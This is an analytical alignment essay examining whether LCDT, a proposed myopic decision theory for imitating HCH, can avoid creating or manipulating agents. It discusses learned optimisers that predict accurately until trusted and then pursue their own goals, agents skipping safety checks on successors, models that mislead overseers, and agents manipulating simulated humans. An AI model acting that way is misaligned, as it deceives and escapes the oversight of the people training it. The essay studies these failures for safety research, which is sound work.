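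A trained approximation, such as a neural network, can cover many more cases than the table. It learns general patterns from example questions and answers, then uses them to answer new questions. Storing these patterns takes much less space than storing the table. However, training requires many examples, and it is uncertain what the network does to get its answers. Because nobody designed the steps, we can't be sure that they don't amount to an agent.

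The last substitute for running an agent is a proof of what it will choose, which someone who has the agent's program can sometimes find. For example, a program might list a million routes between two towns, measure them all and pick the shortest. If exactly one route is perfectly straight, every other route must be longer, so a two-line geometric proof shows which route the program will pick without comparing them all.

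Such a shortcut doesn't always exist. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems can be solved in about n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, but not by any program in n² steps, so no method of proof could reliably solve them within n² steps either. Nobody has shown that predicting human judgement is a problem of this kind, but we also don't have a person's program to reason about. The nearest equivalent would be a description of her brain, and a proof that followed every cell through an hour of thought would come close to running her.

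Some writers on decision theory would say that even a short proof instantiates the agent. According to *notes on can you control the past*, a series of comments on an essay by Joe Carlsmith, anyone who reasons accurately about what a decision algorithm returns instantiates it "in the relevant sense". That sense concerns whether two choices are tied together, so that one person's decision tells us what a distant copy of her decides. The proof about the shortest road is tied to the program's choice in this way. But it doesn't compare the routes or try to reach a destination, so it could instantiate the algorithm in that sense without our having to call it an agent.

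### Same answers, same verdict

Collman's main argument applies to all four substitutes. Let A(x) be what the agent does on input x, and let sim_A(x) be what the simulation does. Suppose that

sim_A(x) = A(x) for every x in X

where X is the set of inputs on which one tests for agency. A test that looks only at inputs and outputs receives the same data about both systems, so it must reach the same verdict. If it calls the woman an agent, it also calls the table an agent.

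Collman thought an approximate match would not change much, and the method of Orseau and colleagues supports him. Suppose an imperfect copy of their balloon-seeking triangle makes one stray move, which cuts the ratio in favour of an agent from 940 to 47. An observer who started with even odds would still be about 98% sure that the copy is an agent.

The argument leaves open which part of a system should be labelled an agent. An LCDT agent that imitates HCH perfectly gives all of HCH's answers, so it also counts as an agent under the test. This causes no problem, because the imitator is the agent making the decision, and LCDT cuts only links to other decisions. A problem arises when the imitator treats the simulation as a separate thing that it must set up, adjust and read.

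Hubinger thought this was the core of the problem. An LCDT agent has to break its own decision into smaller computations to carry it out efficiently, and it has to know which of them to label. He pointed out that every theory based on CDT has difficulty with diagrams at several levels of detail, and again hoped that finite factored sets would help. Collman agreed that they might remove problems that came only from how someone had drawn the diagram, but he thought this problem was more fundamental.

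A reply from the proposers' side mentions an argument, not yet written up at the time, that a system able to simulate many different processes is unlikely to be an agent because agents are bad at simulating. This might be right about the simulator as a whole, but for LCDT it also matters whether running one of the simulated processes counts as running an agent.

### Simulating only some of the answers

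Collman himself considered one possible solution. A simulation may have to match the agent on only some inputs, and the agent's behaviour on those inputs alone need not look like an agent's behaviour.

The person at the door, for example, shows that she is an agent by refusing to open it when she knows about the angry dog. If there is never a dog, she only ever responds to a request or to silence, and a button wired to an electric latch would behave the same way. The latch would open the door whatever was behind it, so it is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, which requires an agent to adapt to the effects of its actions.

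Collman later said that this seemed acceptable when an LCDT agent only had to predict HCH on a narrow task, because it would then be enough for some non-agentic method to exist. If people only asked how much weight a simple steel beam can bear, everyone in HCH would use a standard engineering formula, and the LCDT agent could use the same formula without simulating anyone.

The imitator answers one question at a time, and for any single question, a card with "unsafe" printed on it may give exactly the right answer. But some process has to choose the card, and before the question arrives, that process must be ready for any of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible questions. Collman's argument therefore applies to that process rather than to the card.

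### Block's conversational machine

A second response is to judge a system by how it gets its answers. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes the classic case, a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for a fixed time, such as an hour.

The programmers of Block's machine first list every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's remarks all make sense. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next line. When she replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up. It could discuss a bereavement or plan a holiday with her, but it only looks up replies. Block wrote that it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent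 depends on the processing that produces it.

If agency works the same way, two systems can behave identically even though only one is an agent. Collman's argument would still be valid for tests of behaviour, but those tests could not determine whether a system is an agent.

Block was arguing about what we mean by intelligence, so a merely conceivable machine was enough for him, but Hubinger needs one that runs on a real computer. Block's programmers also did the thinking in advance, like whoever fills in the lookup table. So the example shows that a computation can behave like an agent without being one, but it gives no reason to think that a computation that is practical to run can do this.

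Collman anticipated this kind of answer. He said that even if the simulation is a "Chinese room" as far as agency is concerned, it still behaves collectively as an agent. The phrase comes from John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle denied that this amounts to understanding. Some critics answered that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't, and Collman's remark takes a similar view of agency.

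### One test for two jobs

The designers of an LCDT system can't leave that dispute open, because they have to use the same test to label both simulated people and real ones. A test based on behaviour labels the simulation an agent, so the LCDT agent cuts its links to the simulation and can no longer tell which adjustments would improve it. A test applied to each part separately may not label the simulation an agent, but it also won't label a real woman an agent if the model represents her as nerve cells. Collman insisted that an LCDT agent must not be free to influence people just because its model has split them into parts that aren't agents.

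A third kind of test would ask whether the system as a whole contains a process that compares possible actions by their results. The three tests would give these verdicts:

| Test | Table of the woman's answers | Simulation of her whole brain | The real woman, modelled as cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the whole | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Each part separately | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
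| Comparing actions somewhere inside the whole | Not an agent | Agent | Agent |

Hubinger's proposal needs something like the third test, which protects the real woman and still permits some simulations. Nobody knows how to apply this test to an arbitrary mass of cells or numbers. The test also has to count an ability that the person isn't using. The colleague who has ordered tea every day for ten years may order it again without comparing it with anything, but LCDT should still protect her choice.

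A successful non-agentic simulation of HCH would also bring back the agent's incentive to rewrite its model of HCH so that the model always gives the same answer. LCDT removed that incentive only where the simulated humans were labeled as agents. A non-agentic simulation has no such labels, so LCDT leaves the links to it in place. An LCDT agent that is sure it will give the more probable answer then has the same reason as a CDT agent to rewrite the model. To prevent this, designers would have to score the agent's answers against a fixed standard it can't alter, rather than against its model's current output.

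If designers adopted the third test, Hubinger's hope would depend partly on whether an efficient imitation of someone who plans has to do some planning itself. Researchers have some evidence about this from neural networks, much of it from chess.

### Chess without search

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, often millions of them. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could learn to judge moves as Stockfish does, but without searching. They had Stockfish score the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, and trained a network with 270 million parameters to reproduce the scores. The system gives the network a position and each legal move in turn, then plays the move the network rates highest, without playing out any continuations.

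In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the system reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was about 600 points lower, and it did not fully match Stockfish. One weakness was that it could fail to finish games it was winning easily. It would rate several moves as almost certain to win, and because it had no record of its earlier moves, it could keep switching between winning plans. The researchers reduced the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move in some of these positions.

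The result partly supports Hubinger, since it shows that a network can closely approximate a searching program's choices without running that program. But someone first had to run the program, Stockfish, to score the about 15 billion moves in the training data. At 50 milliseconds per move, that would add up to about 24 years of computing on a single processor. Collecting 15 billion answers from HCH in this way would require instantiating the people in it.

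Developers can avoid running HCH in advance by training a network in rounds. A real person answers questions with help from the current network, developers train the network on her answers, and she then answers harder questions with help from the improved version. The network should come closer to HCH with each round, and the real person is the only person who does any thinking. This still leaves open what the network does internally.

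### Look-ahead inside the network

When Ruoss and colleagues wrote "without search", they were describing the program around the network. The network itself might have learned to look ahead.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in the network of another program, Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network with a search, and its developers train the network to predict the moves that the search prefers. Jenner and colleagues switched off the search and studied the network on difficult puzzles. The network keeps separate internal values for each square of the board, so they could replace one square's values with those from a slightly different position and see how much the network's choice of move changed.

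Squares that would matter only later in the best line of play were unusually important to the network's choice of the present move. Some parts of the network carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the network's internal values, and in positions with one clear best line, it identified the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time. These results are good evidence that the network uses information about later moves to choose the present one, but they don't show that it searches through many alternatives as Stockfish does.

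*Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) reported that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead varies a great deal between positions. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) tracked how the network ranked moves from layer to layer. Unlike a lookup table, the network kept changing its ranking until late in the computation, and it sometimes reached the right answer to a puzzle in its middle layers and then dropped it.

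Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, without copying a search program. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck for good. The researchers found that the network formed internal plans for where it would push the boxes. When they altered a plan, the network's moves changed to match. It built its plans in a way that resembled a search running forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once, and it did better when it had extra time to compute before moving.

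*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism in a network of the same type. Some groups of internal values record the direction in which the network will push a box if the box reaches a given square. Learned connections extend these paths one square at a time. The network also learned to backtrack without being programmed to. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which allows another path to replace it.

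The case closest to HCH involves language. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model activated internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a line that led naturally to "habit" instead. Much of such a model's training consists of predicting text written by people, who often choose the rhyme first when they write couplets, and the model had learned to do something similar.

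Neural networks don't always learn to search when a task requires it. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which small networks were trained to find paths through graphs, which are diagrams of connected points. With the right training examples, the networks learned a general method. At each layer, they extended the set of points identified as reachable from each starting point, so a few layers could cover many steps. But the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not solve the problem.

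A network's performance on unfamiliar cases is another clue to whether it has learned a method or a large stock of patterns. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a 270-million-parameter chess network on positions unlike those in its training data. The network followed the rules and found good moves in unusual puzzles. It also adapted somewhat to a chess variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, but it was clearly weaker at this variant than programs that search explicitly.

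### Search and agency

These results are evidence against assuming that a network trained only to give the right answers won't plan. They do not show that it must plan, or plan as much as the system it imitates. Leela's network makes a fixed number of passes over the board for each move, while Stockfish may examine millions of positions. An imitator might replace most of a planner's work with learned patterns and keep only a little look-ahead. It is unknown how little would be enough for HCH, which would have to deal with whatever people asked it, rather than a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

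Even if we fully understood the search inside a network, we would still not know whether the network contains an agent. A satnav searches for the shortest route to an address, but few people would call it an agent for doing so. Working out White's best move in chess means anticipating Black's reply. If working out what a player would do were enough to instantiate that player, a network that works out White's best move would contain an agent for each side.

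The definitions also classify the same network differently. If knights suddenly moved like bishops, a search program with an updated list of legal moves would immediately plan around the change. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained takes only the board as input, so it would go on rating positions as though knights moved in the old way. Under the definition by Kenton and colleagues, the fixed network is therefore not an agent, even if it looks ahead internally. The network together with the process that trained it may be one. A test for whether anything inside the network compares actions by their results might classify the network as an agent because of that look-ahead alone. The method of Orseau and colleagues would probably classify it as an agent whatever happens inside it, because it behaves as if it wants to win.

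Of these definitions, the one by Kenton and colleagues is the most favourable to Hubinger, but it becomes less so as the simulation gets better. HCH would change its advice if someone told it the rules had changed. An imitator that always gave HCH's answers would have to change its advice too, so it would be sensitive to the effects of actions in much the same way.

### Simulated people who might suffer

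Running a person inside a computer may also wrong that person. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this "mind crime". He imagined an AI system that creates trillions of detailed simulations of human minds to improve its understanding of psychology. If the simulations were conscious, the system might expose them to distressing situations to study their reactions, then destroy them once they were no longer useful. This harm could go unnoticed because it would all happen inside the computer.

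The problem is pressing because HCH is so large. If each of the 1,111 people in the earlier example thinks for an hour, the computation for a single question contains about 46 days of thought. Somebody who gave only a 1% chance that such simulations are conscious would still expect about 11 hours of conscious experience per question. A system could avoid some of this by storing answers, so that it never runs the same copy on the same question twice.

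In his comments on LCDT, Holtman also raised the concern that the simulated humans might realise they live in a simulation. He wondered whether they would then seek revenge on the people who had put them there. They might only be able to do so through the answers they give, but the developers want to use those answers.

In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed how to avoid creating people by running computations. He proposed looking for a test that returns 1 for every computation that is a person and either 1 or 0 for anything else. A 0 would guarantee that the computation is not a person, so a system could safely run it. The test would also have to return 0 for enough useful computations, since a test that always returned 1 would never identify anything as safe to run.

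LCDT's agent labels need a similar bias toward caution, but Collman's argument shows how hard it is to be that cautious and still be useful. A test that looks only at behaviour would return 1 for every accurate simulation of a person, even a lookup table, which few people would believe can suffer.

Some researchers expected LCDT to help prevent mind crime. It can give an agent a reason not to run an emulation of a woman, but that reason has nothing to do with her welfare. If the emulation has an agent label, the LCDT agent cuts the link from its choice of question to her answer, so it sees nothing to gain from asking her and would rather save the computing power. It would still run her, even if she suffered, if doing so brought some small benefit that didn't depend on her choices, such as warming a cold room with heat from the processor.

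The protection also depends on whether a computation is labeled an agent, when it should depend on whether the computation can suffer. A computation might feel pain without making any choices. It would not be labeled an agent, so LCDT would give the agent running it no reason to avoid doing so. The training process could also put such a computation into the agent's model before the agent had made any decision.

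## Choosing how to run a simulation that may contain agents

An imitator of HCH has to keep deciding how to use its computing time. It could simulate one person in more detail, reuse another person's old answer, or skip a question that probably won't affect the result. In the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Hubinger claimed that LCDT's main strength is that it lets an agent use its full ability to simulate something efficiently without becoming dangerous, even when the agent divides its resources between several methods of simulation.

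He also claimed that if the model of HCH starts out reasonably accurate, within some "broad basin of attraction", an LCDT agent that imitates it will end up doing what people want. The phrase suggests that small faults should shrink as the agent works on the simulation. This requires the agent to tell whether a change is an improvement. Collman argued that it often can't, because an LCDT agent ignores any effect a change has on the answer through a simulated agent.

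### A change that makes the answers worse

Suppose a simulator answers questions about bridges. Half need only a load calculation, which an ordinary program performs. The other half need the judgement of a simulated engineer, who is labelled as an agent. The program's mistakes spoil 10% of all answers, and the engineer's mistakes spoil another 10%. No question uses both, so their errors never overlap, and 20% of all answers are wrong.

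The simulator can move computing time from the engineer to the program. This lowers the probability of a program error from 0.10 to 0.05 but raises the probability of an engineer error from 0.10 to 0.40, because she has to answer before she has finished thinking. The true probability of a wrong answer rises from 0.20 to 0.45.

An LCDT agent cuts the link from its choice to the engineer's answers. If its prior gives the change probability r, it expects her to spoil an answer with probability

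(1 − r) × 0.10 + r × 0.40 = 0.10 + 0.30r

whether or not it makes the change. Its estimates of the total error are therefore

No change: 0.10 + (0.10 + 0.30r) = 0.20 + 0.30r

Change: 0.05 + (0.10 + 0.30r) = 0.15 + 0.30r

The change looks better by 0.05 for every r, so the agent always makes it.

| | Error without the change | Error with the change |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| LCDT, r = 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
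| LCDT, r = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| LCDT, r = 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

An agent with r = 1 correctly predicts its own error rate of 0.45. It still makes the change, because it wrongly believes that it would otherwise get half of the answers wrong.

More generally, let e_P(a) be the probability of a program error under option a. For any two options a and b, the difference between the agent's estimates is

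E_L(a) − E_L(b) = e_P(a) − e_P(b)

The agent's calculation no longer includes the engineer's errors, so it would accept any amount of damage to her judgement for a slightly better program. It would also reject a change that raised the program's errors from 0.10 to 0.11 and cut the engineer's from 0.10 to 0.01, although the true total would fall from 0.20 to 0.12.

Experience doesn't correct this. After making the harmful change, the agent can learn that 45% of its answers are wrong and record this in its accurate model. But giving the engineer her time back would help only through her answers, and the planning model leaves out that benefit. In that model, giving her time back would only raise the program's errors from 0.05 to 0.10, so the agent doesn't do it.

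An adjustment can also make the planning model inconsistent, as burning the kite did. If the agent deletes a table of past inspections, the agent may be 99% sure that the program can no longer read the table, yet still expect the engineer to consult it half the time.

The effect on HCH itself could be drastic. Suppose that running the copy who considers the steel raises the chance of getting HCH's answer from 0.7 to 0.9, with a penalty of 0.01 for computing time. The whole benefit depends on what the woman at the head does with the copy's reply, so the LCDT agent ignores that benefit and avoids the penalty by not running the copy. It treats the other copies the same way. It ends up simulating one woman working alone, and the developers could have asked her directly instead.

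### Choosing among finished results

An LCDT agent can make good choices about simulated people if it chooses only which results to use. Suppose a fixed rule runs the bridge simulator with both settings and the agent then picks one set of answers. The agent chooses after the engineer has answered in both versions, so there is no link from its choice to the engineer's answers for LCDT to cut. It correctly compares 0.20 with 0.45 and uses the better set.

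This takes a lot of computing because each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the number of versions to run. Twenty such choices require 2²⁰ versions, or a little over a million. Even running HCH once takes too much computation.

Shimi pointed out a related restriction. Designers who want an LCDT agent to improve its model of another agent have to score the improvement by a measure that doesn't depend on what the modelled agent does. He thought they could overcome this. They might, for example, reward the agent for simulating the engineer's brain cells more precisely. But extra precision won't help much if the model connects the cells wrongly, and an agent rewarded for precision has no reason to look for the mistake.

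Nobody has HCH's true answers to compare with a simulator's, so the simulator's developers might not notice that the simulation was getting worse. If they could check the answers, they would soon notice that 45% were wrong.

### Agents that nobody meant to create

Collman agreed with Hubinger that an LCDT agent would not aim to create agents, since agents would be useful mainly for their choices, and an LCDT agent plans as if it could not influence those. But he did not accept that it would therefore create none, because it could still create them as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

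He described how this might happen in a simulator. The LCDT agent adjusts collections of parts at once. This usually makes a useful part more useful, but it occasionally turns a part into an agent. If the LCDT agent acts on 1,000 parts, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming an agent, the probability that at least one does is about 63%. An agent that arises inside a simulation this way, without anyone aiming to create it, is called a side-effect agent.

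This is awkward for the definition of LCDT. The agent cuts links before it compares its actions, so every part must already be labeled as an agent or not. But here the action determines whether a part will be an agent.

If designers label every part that might become an agent, the LCDT agent expects no benefit from improving any of them. If they leave the parts unlabelled, it can improve them, but it will treat any agent that emerges as ordinary machinery and may plan to manipulate it. Updating the labels after each adjustment would protect the new agent from later choices, but would come too late to affect the choice that created it.

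Collman concluded that being completely indifferent to one's influence on something and reliably avoiding its creation "seem fundamentally incompatible". To see why, let p(a) be the probability that action a creates an agent, and let D be the harm if it does. A CDT agent subtracts p(a) × D from the value of a. If an LCDT agent treats the existence of the inner agent as something it can't influence, it subtracts

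D × Σ π(a′) × p(a′)

from the value of every action. Making D a thousand times larger then has no effect on what it chooses.

The incompatibility is slightly less complete than this suggests, because LCDT as defined cuts only links into decisions. Suppose a program inspects the simulator and subtracts 1 from the agent's utility for every agent it finds. The adjustment changes a part's structure, which the program reads. That path contains no decision, so the LCDT agent has a reason to avoid adjustments that create agents.

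However, the inspection program needs a reliable test for agency, which nobody has. It also conflicts with the proposal to protect a woman modelled as nerve cells by extending her label to all her parts. If the same rule applies inside the simulator, a new agent's label covers its structure, which cuts the path to the inspection program. Designers could exempt the simulator's parts from the rule, but then the agent could plan to rewrite the simulated humans to make them easier to predict.

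Collman later told Holtman that side-effect agents seemed to be a general problem unless the designers put further restrictions on the LCDT agent.

### Searching for better algorithms

A simulator might also create agents by searching for better programs. It could generate many candidates, test how well each predicts a person's answers and keep the best. Some candidates may be optimisers, programs that search for ways to achieve a goal. Alignment researchers call an optimiser found this way a learned optimiser or mesa-optimiser. It may have a goal other than accurate prediction and still be kept, if pursuing that goal makes it do well in the tests.

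Suppose that one candidate in a million is an optimiser with its own goal, and that these optimisers score slightly better than all the other candidates. A search through 1,000 candidates has about a 0.1% chance of including one. A search through ten million will include about ten, and it will almost certainly pick one of them because they score best. A more thorough search is therefore more likely to end with a program that has its own goal.

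LCDT governs how the outer agent makes choices, but not how a program it has found does. A learned optimiser might use CDT and care about the distant future, which would give it good reason to predict accurately until the simulator relied on it. The outer agent would pass on the optimiser's answers without intending to deceive.

One precaution is to limit the search. Donald Hobson suggested something similar for designing tiny machines, in a comment on the plan for safe AI that Hubinger posted as evhub in November 2021. A computer would try every arrangement of about 100 atoms in a very small box and keep the one that best transmitted a turning force. Hobson accepted that a search over a trillion atoms might find a learned optimiser. He advised keeping each search small and deleting any result that looked able to compute something.

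That rule works for gears because a gear doesn't need to compute anything. A simulator can't use it, because every useful part of a simulated person does need to compute. The simulator could still keep its searches small if someone found a way to build a model of a person from pieces that were each too simple to pursue a goal.

Another option is to search only for programs that use LCDT. The search would need a reliable way to recognise such programs and would have to apply it to every candidate. The programs it found would also be agents, so an outer agent using ordinary LCDT would cut its links to them and couldn't judge how to adjust them.

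### Ranks for LCDT agents

Collman tentatively suggested relaxing the rule for this case. Each LCDT agent would have a number as its rank. An agent of rank n would cut its links to all other agents except LCDT agents with a rank higher than n. (This is different from LCDT[N], in which an agent's influence passes through a fixed number of decisions of any kind.)

Suppose a simulator of rank 1 uses a helper of rank 2. The simulator keeps its link to the helper, so it can predict how an adjustment will affect the helper's work. If the engineer in the bridge example were such a helper, the simulator would correctly compare 0.20 with 0.45 and leave her time alone. The helper could not plan to influence the simulator, because the simulator's rank is lower.

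People have no rank, so agents of every rank cut their links to people. If the simulator's choice affects a helper and the helper's choice affects a person, the simulator still cuts the link into the person's decision, so it has no reason to use the helper to deceive them. Collman hoped that a rule like this could pass LCDT's guarantee from one agent to the next, so that a simulator could safely run certain kinds of agent.

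He thought it probably wouldn't work. The humans in HCH do not use LCDT, so the simulator would still misjudge every change that affected them. Side-effect agents would be a problem too, since nobody would have made them follow LCDT or given them a rank. Even a helper's rank might not last, because an adjustment that made the helper more accurate could also stop it from using LCDT.

### One decision or several

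The way an LCDT agent divides up its own decision, which Hubinger saw as the core of the problem, can change what it chooses. In an example with invented numbers, an agent can either guess HCH's answer and match it with probability 0.6, or first run a calculation that raises the probability to 0.9 but reduces its utility by 0.05.

If the diagram treats calculating and answering as one decision, guessing is worth 0.6 and calculating and then reporting the result is worth 0.85, so an LCDT agent calculates. Now suppose a diagram of the same machine and task has one node for whether to calculate and a later node for what to answer. The agent cuts the link between them because its later answer is another decision. Calculating then seems to reduce the payoff by 0.05 and have no other effect, so the agent guesses.

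The bridge example also depends on this. It assumes that a fixed rule turns the simulation's results into the agent's output. If the agent instead decides separately what to output, it cuts that link too, and even improving the program looks useless to it.

A CDT agent would run the calculation under either diagram, but it can also have trouble when a diagram shows a decision at several levels of detail. Suppose a diagram has a node for the agent's answer and nodes for the processor steps that produce it. If the answer is set to "safe" while the steps still produce "unsafe", the two levels are inconsistent. A theory therefore has to specify which steps change along with the answer, and LCDT must also specify which steps count as separate decisions.

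A calculation that lasts a millisecond seems to be part of the decision it serves, but one that lasts a week, with chances to stop and reconsider, looks more like a series of decisions. There is no obvious place to draw the line between them. If designers treat the whole week as one decision, the agent can use the calculation, but it can also plan a week of steps towards something like the paperclip factory, and the agent's links to other people's choices would still be cut.

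*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests building LCDT on top of learned models that describe the world at several levels, and such a system would have to decide for itself what to label an agent. Even if it labeled everything correctly, the agent would still take the engineer's time away. She is correctly labeled an agent in that example, but the label requires LCDT to cut the link to her, and this causes the mistake. Removing her label would fix the mistake, but it would also leave the agent free to rewrite her.

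### Leaving the simulation to training

Developers could avoid these choices by having a training process build the simulation and choose all its settings. The LCDT agent would only read out the answer. Training can measure how a change affects the final answers regardless of which parts of the simulator are agents, so it would not change the engineer's time, provided it had correct answers for comparison.

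Fixed settings may not suit every question, though. In a later comment on Hubinger's plan, TurnTrout argued that any process that reliably succeeds must behave differently on different problems. Someone who always gets to the store has to take another road when the usual one is closed. A reliable simulator may need to give the engineer more time when a bridge has an unfamiliar design. Training could produce a network that does this, but then the network makes the internal choices, and nothing ensures that it makes them as LCDT requires.

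Hubinger agreed with TurnTrout's argument but said it was irrelevant to myopia as he used the word. That is a fair answer if the question is about the system's goals, but it doesn't help developers whose LCDT agent chooses badly.

If the agent keeps some of the choices, training might teach it a false model that happens to make it choose well. In the bridge example, the model could falsely record that taking time from the engineer would raise the program's errors to 0.35. The LCDT agent would then compare 0.10 with 0.35 and leave her alone, which is the right choice. But an overseer who read the model to learn how the simulator worked would be misled, even though nobody intended this. Rewarding the model for accuracy as well would remove the false entry and bring back the bad choice.

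Hubinger's plan also suggested that the system being trained might carry out its own training, with tools for checking that it stayed safe. An LCDT agent whose goal was for the next version to be safe would skip the check if running it took even 0.01 of effort, because it would assume it couldn't influence the next version's choices, which are another agent's decisions. An imitator whose utility depended only on doing what HCH would do as the trainer would run the check if HCH would.

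Anthony DiGiovanni raised a different objection to the same step. The checking tools are only required to work on systems that aren't deceptive. Since training makes each version more capable, something else would first have to guarantee that the next version wasn't already deceiving the version that checked it.

### The disagreement in November 2021

Hubinger (evhub) replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of the plan by listing several things a safe imitator must avoid, including changing itself into a different kind of agent and starting up other agents that act non-myopically. He said that these problems were not very hard and that LCDT "definitely solves" all of them.

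He made a similar claim to TekhneMakre, who had set out three conditions for an imitator to be free of deception:

- The system is really only trying to imitate.
- It is competent enough not to start trying to do something else by accident.
- Training does not push it into pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Hubinger said that LCDT met the first two conditions and that the third was the real difficulty. TekhneMakre thought even the first was barely consistent. To imitate a person well, a system has to reason about distant consequences and organise its own thinking strategically, and TekhneMakre thought a system doing this was already trying to do something other than imitate.

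The objection seems too strong. Someone can plan her revision for an exam with no aim beyond passing it. But an imitator does have to organise its own thinking, and an LCDT agent chooses badly when it does this. Hubinger's claim about the second condition is also doubtful, because the condition is about creating agents by accident, while LCDT removes the agent's reason to create another agent deliberately.

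In the comment calling LCDT too broken to be useful, Collman also asked whether Hubinger had thought further about the problems from the earlier thread and decided they weren't serious. As of September 2025, Hubinger had not replied to that comment in the discussion.

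## When the deciding agent may itself be simulated

An agent that imitates HCH may have to run copies of people. Somebody else may also run copies of the agent, and a copy that gets the same inputs as the original can't tell whether it is the original. The copy's choice may have effects that the original's choice would not.

### A predictor that runs a copy

In the standard Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes. Suppose the predictor scans the chooser and runs a copy of her in a simulated room with simulated boxes. The predictor puts the million in the real opaque box if and only if the copy takes only the opaque box. The real woman chooses afterwards.

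Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works out how taking one box instead of two changes the original's winnings:

| Who is choosing | Effect of taking one box instead of two |
|---|---|
| The original | −$1,000 |
| The copy | +$1,000,000 |

Let c be the probability she gives to being the copy, and suppose that in either case she wants the original to be rich. CDT then values taking one box above taking both by

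c × 1,000,000 − (1 − c) × 1,000

At c = 1/2 this is $499,500, so she takes one box. She would take one box for any c above 1/1001, or about 0.1%. The decision theory is the same as before, but the diagram now has an arrow from the copy's choice to the prediction.

Cooper and colleagues trace the argument to several writers, including Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Neal in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). David Lewis suggested in 1979 that a predictor could work by making a replica of the chooser, but he did not add that the chooser might then wonder whether she was the replica.

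*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) concludes that a reliable predictor of a person's choice would need a simulation of her so detailed that it amounted to another copy of her. This is because she could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an odd number of letters.

### Replies to the argument

The copy will probably stop existing soon after it chooses, before it can spend the money. If the chooser wouldn't care about the original if she were the copy, she should decide as if she were the original, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds this indifference to the original bizarre and perhaps incoherent. He argues that someone who cares about herself but not about people almost exactly like her would have no reason to care about her own future self. This is a reasonable reply for people, but researchers on myopia were trying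 to build agents that don't care about their future selves.

A predictor may also work without simulating the chooser. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, reading and diet. Someone with access to church membership lists or restaurant records might predict the residents' choices with 80% accuracy. Since this method involves no simulation, the chooser knows she is not a simulation, and Neal recommends taking both boxes.

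Cooper and colleagues consider a broader view, on which an agent should perhaps identify with anything that will act exactly as the agent does, however it works. A lookup table of the woman's answers could then give her a causal reason to take one box. This resembles Collman's argument that a perfect simulation of an agent must count as an agent, but here the agent applies the argument to itself.

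The causal reason also depends on how the predictor uses its copies. Suppose it runs three and goes by the majority. If the other two are certain to take one box, the third cannot change the prediction. The chooser then loses nothing by taking both boxes if she is a copy, and gains $1,000 if she is the original. Neal calculates that someone who can randomise should take one box with probability about 0.99983. This earns only eight cents more on average than always taking one box, but it means the original and her copies should not always do the same thing.

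### What LCDT does with the same predictor

Shimi and Hubinger did not test LCDT on this problem. The answer below is derived from their definition and does not appear in their post or its comments.

If the agent is the original, nobody responds to its choice, so there is no link to cut. If it is the copy, its choice affects the money through the predictor. That path doesn't go through the original's choice, because the original can't see into the opaque box before choosing.

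Suppose the predictor has an agent label. The LCDT agent cuts the link from the copy's choice to the predictor's decision, so it expects the opaque box to contain the million with some fixed probability whatever it does. As a copy, it then has no effect on the money. The advantage of taking one box becomes

c × 0 − (1 − c) × 1,000

which is −$500 at c = 1/2. The agent takes both boxes for every c below 1. Its copy does the same, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the original gets $1,000.

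If the predictor is an unlabelled mechanism, the LCDT agent keeps the link and does the same calculation as CDT. It takes one box at c = 1/2, and the original gets the million.

The difference between these cases can be slight. A man might watch the copy and then decide whether to fill the box, or he might have programmed a machine years ago to do it. If he used the machine, he made his decision before the copy chose, so LCDT doesn't cut the link from the copy's choice to the box. Anyone who wants to influence an LCDT agent can therefore fix a rule in advance and let a machine apply it.

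The same trick works when an agent's predecessor simulates the agent to decide whether to create it. Suppose the agent can take 1 unit of utility or give it up to benefit its predecessor. If the predecessor decides after seeing the simulation, an LCDT agent cuts the link from its own choice to that decision and takes the unit. If the predecessor has left the decision to a fixed program, the agent keeps the link and may give up the unit so that it will be created.

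### A thousand copies

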